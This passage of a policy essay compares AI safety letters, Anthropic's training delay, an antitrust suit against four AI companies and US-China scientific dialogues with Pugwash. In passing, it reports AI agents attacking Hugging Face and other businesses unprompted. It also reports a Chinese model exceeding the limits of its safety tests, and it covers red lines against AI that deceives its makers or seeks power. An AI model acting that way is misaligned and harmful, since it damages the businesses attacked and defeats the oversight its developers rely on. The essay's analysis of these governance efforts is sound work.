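A list of signatories has to be balanced between the parties whose agreement is needed, and these differ from one AI proposal to another. An American law needs votes from both left and right, so Bannon's name was useful on the superintelligence statement. A slowdown by American companies needs the agreement of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the employees' list covered them well. But the twenty most prominent people on that list all work for American organisations, so a Chinese official could learn as little from it about Chinese companies as an American official could learn about Moscow from Russell's eleven names.

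The extinction statement came closest to drawing signatories from both the companies and the rival states, perhaps because it called for no specific measure. The pause letter called for a specific one, which several of its signatories turned out not to want.

The lists of signatories also overlap, as the two from 1955 did. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and the employees' appeal. Their later signatures show they were still willing to take part, but a count of independent witnesses to the danger should include each of them only once.

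### Four companies and a lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that he thought a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, if more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees and linked to their statement, but he did not say that any open letter had changed his mind.

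His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

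Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what the others did. The arms control equivalent would be admitting resident inspectors before any treaty required them, which the Soviet Union refused to do throughout the test ban talks. If evaluators can see whether a company is keeping its commitments, its rivals have less reason to fear that it will cheat.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, so within hours the heads of four competing companies had told one another, their employees and the public that they favoured slowing down. Russell's two duellists, each afraid to be the first to propose terms, had no such exchange. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", in a passage that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted on 6 September. A researcher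 who read these statements had good reason to raise their estimate of how many companies would take part.

Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, for instance by fixing prices or holding back improvements. The plaintiffs argue that the four leaders made such an agreement, largely through their statements of 12 September, and that it would give customers less for their money. They trace its beginnings to the employees' appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

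The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They complain that the companies tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between companies controlled its safety. He and Amodei agree that the danger is grave but disagree about who should be allowed to deal with it.

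These are allegations, and four men who say they support a proposal have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. None of them named a rate of progress or a date. But the suit exposes a legal difficulty that the scientists of 1955 did not face. A public statement helps people coordinate by showing each of them that the others are ready, but a plaintiff can present those assurances in court as evidence of collusion. A conditional signature is riskier still. "I will slow down if you do" helps overcome everyone's reluctance to go first, but it is also very close to the definition of an agreement between competitors. Amodei had seen the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

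### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

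But a delay can hurt one company considerably while hardly affecting when the industry reaches a given level, since other companies continue working.

The announcement is still the closest thing in these years to a pledge that its author had already begun to keep. It was better evidence of the company's intentions than a signature, because a company that did not mean what it had said in September could have signed another letter without giving anything up. It was also not the only step that involved a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving many researchers from improving its models to working on safety.

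Anthropic's training delay will matter much only if other companies follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies partly on the market to bring this about. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take an interest. He also wants a law that provides for risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and limits on speed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay and the proposed guardrails together. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one part of his commentary "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". OpenAI had stopped training at least once that summer, but in response to an accident. It is too early to tell whether any company will slow down because Anthropic did.

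### How AI differs from the bomb

None of the 1955 signatories could have stopped a hydrogen bomb from being built. Several of the AI signatories run the companies whose work they describe as dangerous, and Amodei can postpone a training run. Their appeals are therefore harder to take at face value, since anyone may ask why they do not stop. They answer that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to less worried competitors.

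That answer could describe either a coordination problem or a free-rider problem, and a list of names helps only with the first. Suppose two companies each get 1 if both race and 3 if both slow down, while a company that slows alone gets 0 and one that races alone gets 4. Racing is then better whatever the other does, so knowing that the rival is willing to slow changes nothing, and only inspection and penalties will help. Now suppose both become convinced that an uncontrolled system would ruin its maker too, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Each company now prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. Persuading companies of the danger can therefore turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, which a credible public exchange of intentions may be enough to solve.

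The American companies also have competitors that no American agreement would bind. Amodei rejects stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his estimate, a longer American slowdown would lose that lead unless China slowed as well. Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists are one attempt to address this problem.

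The signatories also ask for a larger sacrifice than their counterparts did in 1955. Russell wanted governments to acknowledge that they would gain nothing from a world war, and most already thought so. Slowing AI means giving up revenue, and perhaps medical and scientific benefits, for as long as the slowdown lasts. The nuclear test ban is a closer comparison than the manifesto, because each government had to give up tests that it considered useful.

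The greatest difference is that people disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the hydrogen bomb. By 1955 nobody seriously disputed that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Sir John Slessor, who thought the bomb would keep the peace, described nuclear war in much the same terms as Russell but disagreed with him about the remedy. With AI, people who sign the same letter may disagree about what the danger is. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and only a few shared the concern about human survival expressed in the letter. Even Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

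The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can now break into real companies without being told to. The claim that AI could cause extinction still depends on a forecast, and Amodei's six to twelve months is one man's estimate. Russell could rely on newspapers to explain the physics and concentrate on who would sign. Organisers of AI statements cannot assume that their readers are already afraid, so evidence and argument probably matter more for them than they did for him.

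### Warning as advertisement

An executive who says his product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors want to hear. Critics have accused AI companies of this for years, and Amodei mentions the charges of "hype" and "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit one's own company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related objection to the September essay. He did not think Anthropic should decide how fast everyone goes when it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous and accepted that Amodei's worry might be sincere.

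The essay gives him some support. Amodei wrote in it that a coordinated slowdown would give more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company has the most advantage to lose.

If an AI executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because the warning helps sell his product, his signature is not evidence of the danger. Hahn and Heisenberg could also be suspected of self-interest in 1955, though to a lesser degree, because condemning the bomb helped their case for a German reactor.

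But the suspicion applies only to some signatures. Hinton and Bengio do not run any of the companies that would profit, and they have repeatedly signed statements, including one calling for a ban on the most ambitious product those companies hope to sell. Advertising also does not easily explain why OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other businesses, which embarrassed the company and gave a congressman an argument for mandatory rules. A firm that only wanted to look powerful would not have needed to hold back its next model for six weeks, though the delay may still have been good publicity for a company that recruits on its reputation for caution. Outsiders can better judge a company's motives when it accepts a limit that it did not write and that its competitors do not have to match, and lets someone else check that it complies. Anthropic's resident evaluators will be able to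 supply some of that evidence if they are free to publish what they find.

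## Scientific dialogues on AI modelled on Pugwash

An American slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead in AI would need some understanding with China, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not speak for anyone there. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have been meeting to work out what such an understanding might contain. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), convened by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

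### Five meetings

At each meeting, a few dozen people, mostly computer scientists with some policy specialists, talk for two to four days and sign a statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text from the fifth, which met at the Royal Society in London.

| Meeting | Subject | Main requests |
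|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their makers, or that enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between states; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
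| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Compulsory safety tests; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI | Tests before release; controls on access; shared warnings; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The requests have changed with the technology. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that enabled cyberattacks. Two years later in London, they said such systems were already in use and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They asked how to keep these systems from people who would misuse them. The red lines proposed in Beijing had not stopped developers from building them.

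The London subject suited a meeting between rivals because neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a criminal gang shuts down a hospital, but the choice did not remove their rivalry altogether. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. They thought delay particularly important for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Several Chinese companies publish their best models in this form, so the Chinese signatories were asking for something that firms at home might resist.

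The scientists in Beijing wrote that in the Cold War, coordination between scientists and between governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The record of Pugwash does not support so strong a claim. Even in its best case, the ABM Treaty, Pugwash's contribution is uncertain, and the arsenals went on growing. The signatories in London chose Chernobyl as their nuclear comparison and said it had "decimated the global nuclear industry". This argument appeals to self-interest, so a company or a government can accept it without believing that AI might end the human race.

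The signatory lists have the political balance that Russell failed to get in 1955. Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 13 were based in China. The leading companies are less well represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have each signed at least once. But the first four lists include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek.

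### Pugwash and the Rome Declaration

Pugwash itself took up AI through a larger and more public event. It was an organising partner of an assembly on AI and nuclear war, held on 14–16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), the initiative came from the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, whose members had spoken at Lindau two weeks earlier, and IPPNW, an international physicians' group. Working groups discussed AI in nuclear command and control, autonomous weapons and escalation at "machine speed". In her keynote, Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, said humanity stood at "another historic crossroads" (Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026)).

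The organisers combined the two methods of the 1950s, closed meetings and public declarations. *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* (Mares) reports two days of closed meetings with more than two dozen laureates, followed by a public signing on Rome's Capitoline Hill. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants and names experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from a Chinese company.

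The result was the Rome Declaration, which quotes the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in its closing lines. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) demands that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also says that nobody should start, and no government should permit, fully automated "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems without people) unless someone can monitor the process and halt it. Its call for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" came less than two weeks before AI company employees published their own appeal.

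Some of the Declaration is loosely worded. The participants want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, but no government considers its own plans reckless, so negotiators would have to decide what the word covers. The Declaration also ties its proposals on AI to the elimination of all nuclear weapons within an agreed period, which no nuclear power is likely to accept. Pauling's 1957 petition, by contrast, made only one demand. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the text "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules. By early December, no government had proposed the treaty.

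### Who needs persuading

If American scientists changed Soviet policy on missile defence, they did so because they held a view their Soviet colleagues lacked, and because those colleagues could take it to leaders who already had other reasons to want an agreement.

The scientists in IDAIS had less to teach one another. The four conveners all took the danger seriously before they called the first meeting. In China, concern about AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of the people who disagree with these scientists are in the American administration and in companies on both sides.

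Participants can still learn who else would cooperate. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for organisers of unofficial talks, notes that senior figures at several American AI companies had warned of catastrophe. It cites fewer examples from China, among them the corporate signatories in Beijing. Those signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. Americans who assumed that Chinese companies would never discuss limits had some reason to reconsider, even if they learned nothing new about AI.

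Several of the Chinese participants have good access to their government. The organisers report that senior officials met the scientists in both Beijing and Shanghai, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. However, it is easy for a host to express enthusiasm. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) provides better evidence. It lists Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who have all signed IDAIS statements, among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment attributes CnAISDA to years of work by well-placed Chinese advocates, at home and in several international forums, so the three men probably did not owe their influence to IDAIS.

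The link is weaker on the American side. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers describe no comparable session with senior American officials. Another Track II dialogue may have a stronger American link. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run talks on AI since October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, a former American under-secretary of defence (Brookings, 2025).

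### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official US-China talks on AI had stopped after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue in May 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

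Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough from the summit overall, though analysts valued the new working groups.

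Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he described these first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second wording might allow a small drone to choose its own target, which the first might forbid. That same week the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

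So there is a narrow opening. Both governments will discuss warning each other about accidents and keeping people in charge of weapons. Neither has offered to slow its companies down, and Trump has rejected the idea.

Before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained the opening by pointing to new American models that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades, and to Bessent's fear of attacks on banks. In September, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) cited the summer's incidents, in which a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, had also gone beyond the limits of its safety tests. Neither credits IDAIS, the Rome assembly or any other scientific dialogue.

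The dates allow for some influence by the scientists. In April the scientists in London called for cooperation, particularly between the United States and China, and for shared warnings of AI-enabled attacks. By September the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents. But the scientists and the treasury secretary were worried about the same models at the same time, so they may have acted independently. The lack of credit to the scientists is also only weak evidence against their influence, because Evangelista learned much of what he knows about Pugwash from Soviet archives that opened decades later, and nobody can yet read the Chinese equivalents.

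### Papers, companies and secrets

A good argument about AI safety would probably reach China even without IDAIS. Soviet scientists could hardly follow Western debates on nuclear strategy from home, but AI researchers in Beijing and California read each other's papers within days. They can also meet outside IDAIS. In May 2026 Singapore held its second international exchange on AI safety research, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute. Company heads in China and the United States now discuss the risks publicly, according to an article from Tsinghua CISS.

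Other information is harder to share. The most advanced models, and the results of many tests on them, belong to companies that compete with one another and with foreign rivals. A professor who has never worked with an unreleased model can say little about how it behaves, so the companies' absence from these dialogues is a serious gap. By contrast, the physicists at the first Pugwash conference in 1957 included people who had worked on the bomb.

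The law limits what company researchers may say even when they attend. American export rules can treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, though they exempt published research. Some safety work is also dangerous to share, because explaining how a model broke into a network can help others repeat the attack. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the official talks.

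Pugwash participants were able to discuss missile defence despite secrecy, because nobody had to reveal a weapon's design to explain why interceptors might reward striking first. Without mentioning unpublished results, scientists could similarly discuss whether winning a race to build an AI that nobody can control would be worth anything. Xue Lan's more practical suggestion, as reported by Tsinghua AIIG, is to create "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and on recognising each other's standards. The two governments would have to decide in advance what was safe to share.

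### For and against a Pugwash for AI

*AI's Pugwash Moment* (Slaughter and Chehadé, 2023) called on scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. This proposal resembles the large conference that Russell wanted. Pugwash's committee mostly rejected that idea in favour of small private conferences, which IDAIS more closely resembles.

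Supporters can point out that IDAIS met three times during the two years when the governments were not talking. An article from China-US Focus argues that experts from universities and companies would also help the official dialogue, since they understand the technology and could make the discussion less political. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that technical experts are needed and cite the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024, but they want a modest exchange of good practice, not an agreement like an arms treaty. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, also rejects the comparison with missiles. Two countries can count each other's missiles and trade reductions, but an AI agent that breaks out of a test is more like a disease, which can escape from one laboratory and harm both countries.

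The most serious objection concerns trust between governments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told the journalist Meaghan Tobin after the Venice meeting that each country feared the other would "zoom ahead" if it slowed down for safety. The American Joint Chiefs made the same objection to a test moratorium in 1954. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that the objection still holds. Friendship and trust between scientists cannot remove this fear, but scientists might reduce it by designing ways to check that a rival is keeping a promise. The Venice request for research on verification may therefore matter more than the red lines.

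Some of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Fu Ying, for example, is a former vice foreign minister. This closeness makes them worth talking to, but it also makes such proposals risky, because Beijing could present a joint statement as proof that Western scientists support its position, as Khrushchev did with the black boxes.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, finds that the United States and China can keep up talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Its main example is an agreement on military encounters at sea.

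Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons may be a better model for AI than its meetings on nuclear weapons, because the workshops that began in 1959 included industry experts as well as academics and official negotiators. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, says the workshops helped lay the framework for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments signed that convention in 1993, thirty-four years after the workshops began, whereas the scientists who met in London in April 2026 expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to do significant damage within a year.
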